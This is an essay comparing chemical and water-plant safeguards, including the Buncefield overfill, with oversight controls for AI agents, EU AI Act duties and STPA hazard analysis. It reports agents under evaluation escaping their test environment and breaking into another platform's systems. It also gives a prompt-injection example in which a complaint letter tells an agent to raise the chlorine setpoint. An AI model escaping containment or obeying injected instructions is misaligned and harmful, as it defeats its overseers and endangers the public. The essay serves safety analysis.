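# Industrial process safety as a model for AI oversight: interlocks, alarms and operator training

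## How a chemical or water plant is kept safe

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites that handle dangerous materials, such as refineries, chemical works, fuel depots and water treatment works. It differs from ordinary workplace safety, which covers things like hard hats and handrails. A site can be good at workplace safety and still have a serious risk of explosion.

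The industry has settled on a fairly standard set of safeguards. Automatic controls hold the plant at its normal values, alarms call an operator when something drifts, interlocks block dangerous actions, and a separate system shuts the process down if the rest fail. Rules also govern who may switch off a safeguard and who may run the control room. Engineers, regulators and AI researchers have proposed the same safeguards for AI systems, above all for agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools. The proposals borrow the industry's terms, most of which have a narrower meaning in a plant than in everyday speech.

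### Filling a tank

In a common arrangement, a pump fills a storage tank through an inlet valve, and the site wants the tank about 70% full (the figure is illustrative). A gauge sends the level to a controller, which makes small adjustments to the valve to keep the level on target. This loop belongs to the basic control system, the automation that holds a plant at its normal operating values. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes in its guidance on control systems that companies install such automation mainly for economic reasons. When engineers assess a plant's risks, HSE wants them to treat a control system failure as a possible cause of an accident, and not to count the system as protection against one.

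Now suppose the tank's inlet valve jams open. When the tank is 80% full, an alarm sounds in the control room. An operator works out that the valve is not responding and diverts the flow to another tank. If nobody reacts, the level reaches 90% and an interlock stops the pump. An interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks an action, or forces a safe one, unless set conditions are met. Here the pump can run only while the level is below 90%, so pressing its start button does nothing until the level drops.

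If the pump's switch has welded shut, the liquid keeps coming. At 95%, a different level sensor signals a different logic unit, which closes a different valve on the inlet. These parts make up a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that acts automatically when the process reaches a dangerous condition. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, covers them from first design to decommissioning. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) publishes a handbook to help plant owners apply it, *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries*, which it reissued in September 2025.

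HSE distinguishes trips from interlocks more strictly than many engineers do in conversation. A trip detects that the process has passed a limit and takes action, while an interlock stops an operator or controller from doing something that could start a hazard. An interlock releases by itself once conditions are right again, but a trip should stay tripped until a person resets it, unless the site can justify a different arrangement. By these definitions, the pump stop at 90% is a trip, and the disabled start button afterwards is an interlock.

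Closing the last valve is a small emergency shutdown, an automatic or manual action that takes all or part of a plant to a safe state, in which the hazard is gone and can stay gone without further control. Tanks are easy to make safe because the liquid stays where it is once the inflow stops. A reactor whose chemicals give off heat as they react is much harder. It may need cooling, stirring or an injection of inhibitor to stop the reaction running away, and HSE points out that losing any one of these supplies can itself start the accident. Switching everything off is therefore the wrong way to shut down such a plant.

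### Separation, power loss and proof tests

A tank's controller and its shutdown valve need separate level gauges, despite the added cost. If they shared one gauge and it stuck at 70%, the controller would keep filling the tank and the shutdown valve would stay open, because the reading would look normal. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

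Two systems with separate sensors can still fail together because of other things they share. HSE lists power supplies, cable routes, the room the systems stand in, maintenance procedures and the people who carry those procedures out. A duplicate protects against a part that wears out at random, but two identical units contain the same design mistake. HSE describes pairs of identical control processors that check each other as "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure". Protecting against a shared mistake requires a different technology, manufacturer or software. For lesser safeguards, those that cut a risk by a factor of ten or less, HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity* asks for independence from the control system "wherever reasonably practicable", which leaves some room for interpretation.

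Engineers usually design shutdown valves to close when power is lost. Compressed air or an electric signal holds the valve open against a spring, and if the air or signal fails, the spring closes it. A cut cable, a blown fuse or a failed logic unit therefore closes the valve just as a genuine emergency would, so the most likely breakdowns move the plant towards its safe state. This design causes some unnecessary shutdowns. It also doesn't work where safety depends on something that must keep running, such as cooling water. In those cases the back-up supply becomes part of the safety system, and HSE expects a site to show by test that the reserve is big enough.

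Even a separate, fail-safe system can be broken without anyone knowing. Operators soon notice a bad controller because the level wanders, but a shutdown valve may sit unused for years, and if it has seized open, normal running won't reveal it. So technicians carry out proof tests, operating the safeguard at set intervals to find hidden faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical/Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of an undetected dangerous fault grows after each test and falls only when somebody finds and repairs the fault. Any reliability figure for the system therefore assumes that the tests happen on time and catch every fault.

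Tests of safety equipment often don't catch every fault. A canister of explosion-suppressing powder, for example, can't be test-fired without destroying it. Technicians can't test some components in the usual way while the process is running, and other tests would expose them to toxic or high-pressure material. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wants tests to cover the whole system, from the sensor's connection to the liquid to the valve. It also wants the test procedure to say how the technician returns the sensor to service afterwards and how someone verifies that this was done.

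### Bypasses, alarms and operators

A bypass is the deliberate disabling of a safeguard, normally for a limited time and with authorisation. Plants allow bypasses so that they don't have to shut down each time a technician recalibrates a sensor. On the example tank, the technician asks to take the high-level sensor out of service for the afternoon. If an authorised person agrees, the site records which safeguard is out and until when, and may post someone to watch the level. HSE expects written procedures for authorising, securing, recording, monitoring, reviewing and resetting overrides. *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), from the British Fluid Power Association (BFPA), has workers undertake to get authorisation before they disable or override safety equipment, depart from a procedure or cross a barrier. The BFPA counts alarms and monitoring equipment as safety controls, so permanently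 silencing an irritating alarm is also a bypass.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes alarms as notifying operators of a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "that requires a timely response". A message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm. Neither is a fault that maintenance staff can look at next week, which HSE suggests recording in a log. For each alarm, the site writes down its cause, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long they have to do it. The international standard for managing alarms in the process industries, IEC 62682, developed from ISA-18.2, an earlier standard from the International Society of Automation.

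An alarm does not change the level in a tank by itself, so HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the sounder, the operator and the valve the operator closes as a single function, which fails if any one of them fails. An alarm of this kind that a site relies on to prevent a major accident is classed as a "highly managed alarm" and gets extra documentation, training and testing. AIChE divides the operator's response into noticing, diagnosing and acting, and attributes most failures to the first two. It is much less common for an operator to know what to do and then turn the wrong valve. HSE usually assumes that, even in a well-designed system, the operator fails to take the right action about one time in ten.

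When a safety function needs a person to act, HSE counts that person as part of the safety system, so the site has to make sure they are qualified. This means training them for particular tasks and checking that they can do the work before relying on them. For alarms, HSE's guidance calls for a clear written response that is simple, always the same, and practised by the operator. AIChE adds that a trained operator checks an alarm against other readings, such as upstream and downstream levels for a low-flow alarm, and is slow to dismiss it without evidence. The qualification requirement covers the people who maintain and test the safeguards as well as those in the control room.

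### A chlorine dosing pump

A water works adds chlorine to kill germs that would make the water unsafe to drink, but far too much chlorine is also harmful. In a simple arrangement, a dosing pump injects chlorine solution into the water main, and the basic control system sets the pump's speed based on the water flow and a chlorine reading taken further down the pipe. If the chlorine analyser gets dirty and reads low, the control system speeds up the pump. The reading barely moves, so the system speeds up the pump again.

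A high-flow cut-out deals with this. A separate sensor on the chlorine line measures the flow of solution, and a relay cuts power to the pump's motor if the flow exceeds a fixed limit. Because the cut-out relies only on this sensor and not on the dirty analyser, it responds the same way whether the excessive dose began with a faulty controller, a typing error or an intruder on the network. Under HSE's general guidance, the relay should act directly on the contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the motor, because a stop command sent through programmable motor controls can fail in ways that are hard to predict. The pump should then stay off until a person resets it. An interlock can also keep the pump off when no water is flowing past the injection point, so that strong chlorine solution doesn't collect in the pipe.

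If the cut-out only stops the pump, it replaces one hazard with another, because the works continues to send out water, now without disinfectant. A complete design would also stop the outflow or switch to treated water from storage. Engineers therefore have to define the safe state for the whole works, not only the pump.

### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the United Kingdom, had several of these safeguards: a level gauge, three alarms, an independent high-level switch and a red emergency stop button. The official account of why they failed is *Buncefield*, published in February 2011 after the criminal trials had ended. It comes from the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate major accident hazards. The same regulators had investigated the companies for the prosecution,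 which could have affected their account, but most of what follows concerns equipment and timings.

On the evening of Saturday 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, and the level on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. All three high-level alarms relied on that gauge, so none of them could sound. The independent switch, higher up, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and set off a final alarm, but it did not respond either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the tank roof.

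In the still air a white vapour cloud spread to a diameter of about 360 metres. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed it and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm button at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) put the damage at more than $1.6 billion.

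The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance at the end of August. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never established the cause. The supervisors did not enter the failures in the site's defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking. A cross-check against the filling data might have exposed the flat reading that night, but accounts differ on whether the installed system could do one. The Competent Authority writes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the installed system already had a similar function, but apparently nobody had set it up correctly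 for Tank 912.

The switch is the more instructive failure, because somebody had tested it. TAV Engineering had designed it with a lever for proof testing. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit just as a full tank would, and afterwards the technician was meant to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there. The lever could also drop below the horizontal, a position meant only for switches that detect low levels. On Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. TAV never told the installers that the padlock kept the switch working. Motherwell's staff apparently took it for an anti-tamper device and left it off, so the lever could stay down after a test, or fall by itself, and disable a switch that had just passed. After the accident TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal.

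The gauge and the switch were physically independent, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same management failed to follow up faults in either. According to the Competent Authority, the bad gauge made the site depend more on the switch, while the switch was often out of action, which made the site depend more on the gauge. The site had also tolerated missing protection before. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use until a new switch arrived on 1 July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had run for at least nine months without a working switch. These were in effect bypasses, but without the time limit and controls that a bypass should have.

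The emergency stop button was a picture on the screen. Nobody had ever connected it to the valves, and some supervisors did not know this. To stop either of the two pipelines that other sites controlled, supervisors could telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site. Otherwise they depended on a high-level switch.

The supervisors had come to rely on the alarms to control filling. They let the level rise until one went off, and took silence to mean that all was well. When space was short, they sometimes let the level pass even the highest of the three alarms. The single screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and no one told the supervisors. They worked 12-hour shifts,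 up to 84 hours in seven days with overtime, and had brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. These conditions make it hard to attribute the accident simply to operator error.

Secondary protection failed as well. The walls around the tanks leaked at joints and pipe openings, and fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. The courts convicted five companies, which, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*, paid almost £10 million in combined fines and costs. TAV and Motherwell, whose misunderstanding over a padlock had disabled the last automatic safeguard, were each fined £1,000.

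The Competent Authority found no new lesson here about preventing major accidents. The site's manuals already required most of what was missing, and auditors had checked that management systems existed but not that anyone used them. The changes that followed were mostly meant to ensure that people followed existing principles. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, from PSLG, a joint group of regulators and industry, gives guidance on meeting the investigation board's recommendations. Under this guidance, depots that store petrol should have automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge and meets IEC 61511. They should proof-test every element of it, log overrides, and ensure that staff in safety-critical jobs are competent. The site receiving the fuel should be able to stop a delivery itself, without having to telephone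 anyone.

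## The case for copying plant safeguards into AI systems

The high-flow cut-out on a chlorine pump stops an overdose whatever caused it. The case for copying plant safeguards into AI systems rests mostly on this property, because the causes of an AI system's mistakes are unusually hard to find. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) note in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that researchers worried about this well before today's large language models, because "black-box" decisions make failures hard to anticipate or learn from.

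An agent works in a loop much like the tank's level controller. It reads some files or a web page, picks an action, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result. It has far more actions to choose from than the controller, which can only move a valve, but both can act on a bad reading and keep making things worse. If HSE's rule against counting the basic control system as protection also covers agents, a model's training to behave well does not count as a safeguard, and something outside the model has to stop the bad action.

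The rule looks sensible because training isn't fully reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that developers still can't fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving users instructions for crimes. Attackers get past the safeguards less often than they used to, but still fairly often.

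Plant engineers are used to working with mediocre safeguards, including an operator whom HSE expects to fail about one time in ten. If a second safeguard also fails one time in ten, and the two fail independently, both fail together one time in a hundred. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar argument against what it calls the "unitary model of AI safety", the search for one extremely dependable technique. No known technique is dependable enough, so several weaker ones have to be combined. But the one-in-a-hundred figure holds only if the failures are independent, and at Buncefield the same contractor had worked on both the gauge and the switch.

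In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default explanation. The panel, a group of 40 experts convened by the UN General Assembly, listed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, according to extracts in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel saw these failures as a reason to combine several layers of safeguards.

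That reading fits Buncefield, where the site's manuals already required most of what was missing. But four kinds of safeguard failed there, so a fifth might have failed too. The panel itself was cautious. One member, Qinghua Lu, said existing practices from other high-risk sectors give AI a starting point but "may not be enough" as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

### A guide for water-treatment operators

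The most literal version of the comparison comes from *Agent Safety*, a chapter of an online guide by a practitioner who publishes as boxwrench. The chapter is undated, but its worked example uses a folder named for May 2026. Boxwrench writes for treatment operators and utility supervisors who may want an agent's help with paperwork, and explains each computer control by comparing it to something they already know from the plant. The chapter lists ways agents go wrong and says each has happened to real users, but it names no cases and reports no tests. It shows that someone who knows water treatment finds the comparison natural, but not that the safeguards work on agents.

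Boxwrench compares an agent to a confident apprentice at the SCADA console, the screens operators use to monitor and control a plant. The apprentice will enter the wrong setpoint at two in the morning without calling anyone first. An agent that keeps retrying a failed task on a paid cloud service resembles a metering pump that gets no confirmation signal and doubles its dose with each retry. An agent with permission to edit files may find that the editing tool can also start a program with internet access, much as a contractor with a key to the chemical room may find an unlocked door to the control equipment.

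Another of the examples, prompt injection, has no good equivalent in conventional automation, where a dirty analyser can feed a controller a false number but can't give it a new task. Prompt injection is an attack that hides commands in text an AI system will read. In the example, a customer's complaint letter contains a sentence telling the reader to approve a 50% increase in the chlorine setpoint, and an agent that processes the letter may treat the sentence as an instruction.

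The chapter's main safeguards pair up with plant practice as follows.

| Control on the agent | What it does | Plant counterpart, according to boxwrench |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Runs the agent in a walled-off environment, with only the files it needs | Training simulator with no connection to the live plant |
| Least privilege | Grants only the folders and tools that the task needs | Contractor's work order that names which gates the keys open |
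| Separate credentials | Keeps passwords where the agent cannot read them | Locked key cabinet behind the supervisor's desk |
| Spending cap | Cuts off a paid AI service at a set amount | High-flow alarm on a chemical pump |
| Approval prompt | Makes a person agree before a deletion, payment or other listed action | Two-key override of a dosing setpoint |
| Growing permissions | Reduces supervision as the agent proves reliable at one type of task | Training of a new operator |
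| Kill command | Ends the agent's process | Emergency stop |
| Transcript | Records what the agent did and produced | Alarm history |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. The spending cap is a stronger safeguard than its label suggests. Boxwrench recommends a hard cap at the provider, plus e-mail alerts at 25, 50 and 75% of the budget. The e-mails are alarms, since they only help if someone reads them and acts. The cap works like the cut-out on the chlorine pump, because it takes effect without anyone having to act.

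The approval prompt is weaker than the two-key override because it needs only one person to agree to a request from software, rather than two authorised people. The kill command also does less than a plant's emergency shutdown, which has to end in a safe state. In one of the chapter's own cautionary examples, a half-finished database change, stopping the agent would leave the database broken.

The comparison with operator training is the most detailed. On the first task of a given type, the user watches and approves every action. By the tenth, the user checks the result before anyone else relies on it, and by the hundredth, random spot checks are enough. Each new type of task starts again at full supervision, just as an operator certified on sand filters still needs training on membranes. Boxwrench never drops the spot checks, because an agent doesn't develop an experienced operator's sense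 that something is wrong.

### Drafting a compliance report

The worked example in *Agent Safety* is a monthly compliance report. The operator creates a new folder and manually copies in an export from the laboratory database and last month's approved report. The agent can read these files but can write only to an empty drafts folder. The model runs on the operator's own computer with no network connection. It has tools for reading and writing files, and perhaps for searching them, but no command line with which to run other programs.

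The first time, the operator approves each action at the terminal. In the example, the agent tries to open a file of customers' personal data that the operator forgot to take out of the export. The operator refuses and removes the file. For at least the first three reports, the operator checks the figures by hand against the laboratory database. A person always signs and submits the report.

This is layered protection on a small scale. The operator made a mistake when preparing the folder, and the approval prompt gave them a second chance to notice it. If the operator had clicked "yes" out of habit, the missing network connection would still have kept the data on the computer. However, Boxwrench invented the episode, so it illustrates how the layers should work but isn't evidence of how often they do.

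The chapter also covers what users should do when something goes wrong: stop the agent, preserve the record before repairing anything, find the layer that should have prevented the damage, and add another. Boxwrench recommends that users write the incident down for the next person, which the supervisors at Buncefield did not do when their gauge stuck.

Boxwrench bars agents from holding credentials for production SCADA or other systems that run equipment, "not even read-only", because an attacker or a clever agent may be able to use some read-only connections to write to the system. It also bars them from accessing production databases or customers' personal data, and from sending e-mail from a real account. Boxwrench compares the live system to an energised 480-volt conductor, which workers isolate and tag before they touch it.

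The ban is good process safety, since removing a hazard is usually better than guarding it. It also limits how far the chapter supports the case for copying, because the final checklist accepts only tasks where the worst mistake is recoverable in under an hour. The chapter draws the closest parallel with plant safeguards, but it relies on them only for office work and keeps the agent out of anything more dangerous.

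### Which way the borrowing ran

Sandboxes, restricted permissions and saved transcripts were already ordinary computing practice, and Boxwrench did not get them from a water works. The chapter presents its plant comparisons as translations of controls with "IT-side names". If AI developers had taken the controls from chemical plants, the plants' safety record would count somewhat in the controls' favour, but comparing them to plant controls for teaching purposes does not provide that support.

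Computer security may also have arrived at similar safeguards independently, which would be mild evidence that they suit fallible controllers in general. Ee and colleagues report that the US Department of Defense defined "defense-in-depth" for its computer systems in a directive of October 2002, and that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute published its own version in 2006. The nuclear industry used the same name for an ordered sequence of levels, from preventing small deviations to limiting the harm from an accident. Computer security never settled on one scheme. Some practitioners list the barriers an intruder must cross, and others sort safeguards into physical, technical and administrative ones. The two versions seem to have developed in parallel, but Ee and colleagues don't trace where the computing version came from, so some early borrowing is possible.

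A proposal written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy deliberately borrows from fields that rely on layered safeguards, including aviation, nuclear power, biosecurity and chemical plants. The proposal argues that advanced AI resembles these fields because failure is very harmful, the technology is complicated and it is uncertain what will go wrong. Its opening example is the B-52 bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation sequence, and only the last of its four safety mechanisms held.

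Ee and colleagues mention chemical plants only in passing, once as users of "layers of prevention analysis". The industry calls this method layer of protection analysis and uses it to estimate how often all the independent safeguards against an accident would fail together. Ee and colleagues don't explain how it works. They draw more from nuclear power, where they find three useful principles: safeguards should be independent, differ in design and have backups. Their example of lost independence is Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries.

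Even so, Ee and colleagues advise against copying nuclear safety directly. Engineers can estimate how often hardware fails, but they can't do the same for AI software. Reactors also come in a few well-understood designs and can usually revert to a safe state by shutting down. The paper therefore takes most of its practical measures from cybersecurity, where systems change quickly, defenders face about 20,000 newly disclosed software vulnerabilities a year and attackers look for weak points. It supports copying the principle of layered safeguards but offers little support for copying a plant's equipment.

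Other AI researchers took the principle from accident research, usually through the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied the model to AI companies, with safety culture, information security and anomaly detection among the slices. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also adopted it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributed another borrowed method, the safety case, to aviation, medical devices and defence software. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

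Bengio and colleagues list far more such practices in the 2026 edition, mostly without giving their origins. They describe fishbone diagrams, which sort the possible causes of an incident, as well established, and risk registers as common in many industries. Probabilistic risk assessment, which puts numbers on chains of failures, is one they say researchers have adapted for advanced AI. The lists also include:

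- the bowtie method, a diagram that shows where safeguards could prevent an event or limit its effects
- STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions across machines, people and organisations
- incident reporting
- layered defences, which they illustrate with vaccines, masks and hand-washing
- sandboxes and human oversight.

Most of these are ways of analysing or managing risk. The lists of mitigation practices and technical safeguards omit proof tests, authorised bypasses and operator qualification, the routines that keep a plant's equipment in working order. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence of how well current AI risk management works in practice. They note that AI companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that new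 AI safety practices are often out of step with established risk management and may undermine it.

Accounts differ on where these safeguards came from. Lu credited aviation, medicine and cybersecurity when she presented the UN panel's findings. Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* credited aviation and nuclear power for the panel's proposals, which included activity logs and kill switches. Neither mentioned chemical plants. The safeguards resemble those used in process safety, but most have not been shown to come directly from chemical or water plants.

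### The same safeguards in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, makes several of these safeguards legal duties for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by use. An AI safety component in a public water supply is high-risk, while an agent that drafts office documents generally isn't, even if it could delete many files.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system is running. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

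Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". "Safe state" is a process-industry term, but the Act doesn't define it or explain what it would mean for a system that produces decisions or text. The requirement probably comes more directly from EU product-safety law, which has long required emergency stops on machinery.

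Article 14 also contains a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule has people check the system's output, whereas a two-person override in a plant controls who may change a safeguard or a critical setting.

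Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the user organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. HSE's guidance on plant operators is more specific, and recommends a written and practised response for each alarm.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, there will be no record of how they work when regulators can enforce them.

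## The case for copying hazard analysis rather than devices

Boxwrench's table and the EU's AI Act both list safeguards to put in place. Before choosing safeguards, engineers in system safety, a field that owes much to Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ask how a whole system, including its people and managers, could get into a dangerous state. Supporters of this approach think AI developers who borrow interlocks and alarms without this analysis miss the most useful thing industry has learned.

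### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Most of the safeguards on the example tank deal with a broken part, such as a stuck gauge or a welded switch. Leveson is more concerned with accidents that need no broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies her ideas to AI, points out that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly, because the action was wrong for the conditions at the time. Adding a second gauge doesn't prevent this kind of accident if the first gauge was reading correctly.

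Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of its examples is the crash of 7 May 2016 in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway and the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. Federal investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The crash therefore happened with the automation working as designed and the driver, in a sense, using it as the design allowed.

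Leveson argues that investigators who look for a chain of events tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's mistake. She treats operator error as a product of the conditions people work in, which fits Buncefield, with its long shifts and single screen. She also doubts that probabilities are always the best way to understand risk, and instead works with constraints, which are conditions the system must always meet. Physical design can enforce a constraint, but so can software, a procedure, a regulator or a workplace where people report problems.

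Buncefield doesn't entirely support her, though, because a working high-level switch should have stopped the delivery. The system view explains why the site put up with faulty equipment better than it explains how the petrol got out.

Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) made the same case against the first full *International AI Safety Report*. He objected that the report dealt mainly with technical fixes, and argued that AI researchers often mistake a reliable model for a safe system. The report recognised the need for system safety, but he complained that its executive summary left this out. The 2026 edition names STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, but only as one entry in a long list of practices.

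### Failure rates and machine learning

Another objection to copying devices concerns their reliability figures. Plant engineers give a safety function a target called a safety integrity level, expressed as a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the safeguard fails when it is needed. They can estimate this probability for hardware from measured random failures, because relays and valves wear out at fairly well-known rates.

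Software doesn't wear out. As Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains, a software fault comes from the design and goes away only when someone changes the design. Developers of safety-critical software therefore follow stricter and stricter methods as the target level rises. She sees two obstacles to doing the same for machine learning:

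- Nobody can quantify a model's new and unpredictable failures as engineers have for control equipment, so it is hard to say how much risk from a particular hazard is tolerable.
- Many of the techniques that give confidence in ordinary software, including mathematical proof and comprehensive testing, don't carry over to models. A model's designers decide how it learns, but not what it learns.

This weakens the one-in-a-hundred arithmetic for layered safeguards when one layer is a guard model (an AI model that screens another model's inputs, outputs or actions). Nobody has a dependable one-in-ten figure for such a layer, although the relay on the chlorine pump still has one. Khlaaf's objection therefore counts against giving AI components plant-style ratings, and much less against putting ordinary hardware around them.

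Khlaaf also thinks AI researchers have borrowed the wrong analysis. Several had adopted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and was designed for hardware. She partly blames the separation between AI research and safety engineering, because AI researchers picked up the techniques without the unwritten knowledge of when to use them. She makes a related complaint about "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. To a safety engineer, a system that does exactly what its designers intended can still be dangerous.

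### STPA on a chlorine setpoint

Leveson and John Thomas set out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in a 2018 handbook. According to Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, engineers use it widely in aviation, carmaking, rail and defence. Mylius does not list chemical plants, which have long relied on an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) considered HAZOP for AI but set it aside because it assumes a well-defined process with a clear design intent. So people who want AI developers to copy industry's hazard analysis are often thinking more of aircraft than of refineries.

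To see how STPA works, suppose a water works gives an agent access to its flow and chlorine readings. The agent may propose a new chlorine setpoint, which is the basic control system's target concentration, but an operator has to approve it. An interlock rejects any proposal outside a permitted range, and an alarm sounds if the agent tries to do anything except propose.

The analyst first lists losses, the outcomes that the people affected would not accept. In this example, they include illness among customers and an interrupted water supply. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. The list includes only states that the works should never be in and has some power to prevent. One hazard is that water leaves the works without enough disinfection, and the corresponding constraint is that it must not.

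The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The operator controls the setpoint, the control system controls the pump, and both receive readings of flow and chlorine. The agent reads the same data and sends proposals to the operator. The diagram should also include the engineers who chose the permitted range and the supplier that updates the agent's model. According to Dobbe, any controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process and a model of how the process behaves. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

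The analyst then asks the same four questions about how each control action in the diagram could be unsafe. For the operator's approval, the answers might be as follows.

| How the approval could be unsafe | Example at the water works |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't give it | A proposal to raise the setpoint waits unread while disinfection gets worse |
| The operator gives it when it is unsafe | The operator approves a reduction while one treatment tank is out of service, which the agent's data don't show |
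| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves a reduction after the conditions that justified it have changed |
| It stays in force too long or ends too soon | A night-time setpoint remains in place the next day |

The last step is to work out causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe action could happen. One scenario for the late approval begins at four in the morning, when demand is low and the water stays in the tank long enough for a lower concentration of chlorine to disinfect it. The agent correctly proposes a reduction. The operator is busy with a pump fault and doesn't approve the proposal until half past six, when households are waking up and the flow has doubled. The water now spends half as long in the tank, so the lower concentration no longer disinfects it properly.

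Nothing has broken. The interlock accepts the proposal because the works uses that setpoint at night. The agent's alarm does not sound because the agent has only made a proposal. The chlorine analyser shows the concentration the operator approved, and the pump's high-flow cut-out guards only against overdoses. Someone who examined only the agent would find a correct calculation, because the danger comes from the delay between the agent's proposal and the operator's approval.

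The analyst would ask why the operator approved an out-of-date proposal. Perhaps the screen didn't show the proposal's age or the flow it assumed. Perhaps the operator thought the agent rechecked each proposal before it took effect, while the agent's designers expected an answer within minutes. Either explanation suggests a remedy, such as making a proposal expire after ten minutes or whenever the flow changes by more than a set amount. An experienced operator might have thought of all this without any method, but an analyst using STPA asks about timing for every control action, even without a particular reason to do so.

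### Trials on AI systems

Researchers have tried STPA on several kinds of AI system and have repeatedly found problems that lie outside the model. It is less clear whether these are the problems that matter most.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied STPA and FMEA to software that generates images from text. They looked at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with others in a product, and its use by artists. They gathered information through workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 industry experts, after which each analysis of a single stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The team found technical, social and ethical hazards without detailed knowledge of the model, but described the exercise as an illustration, not a full analysis.

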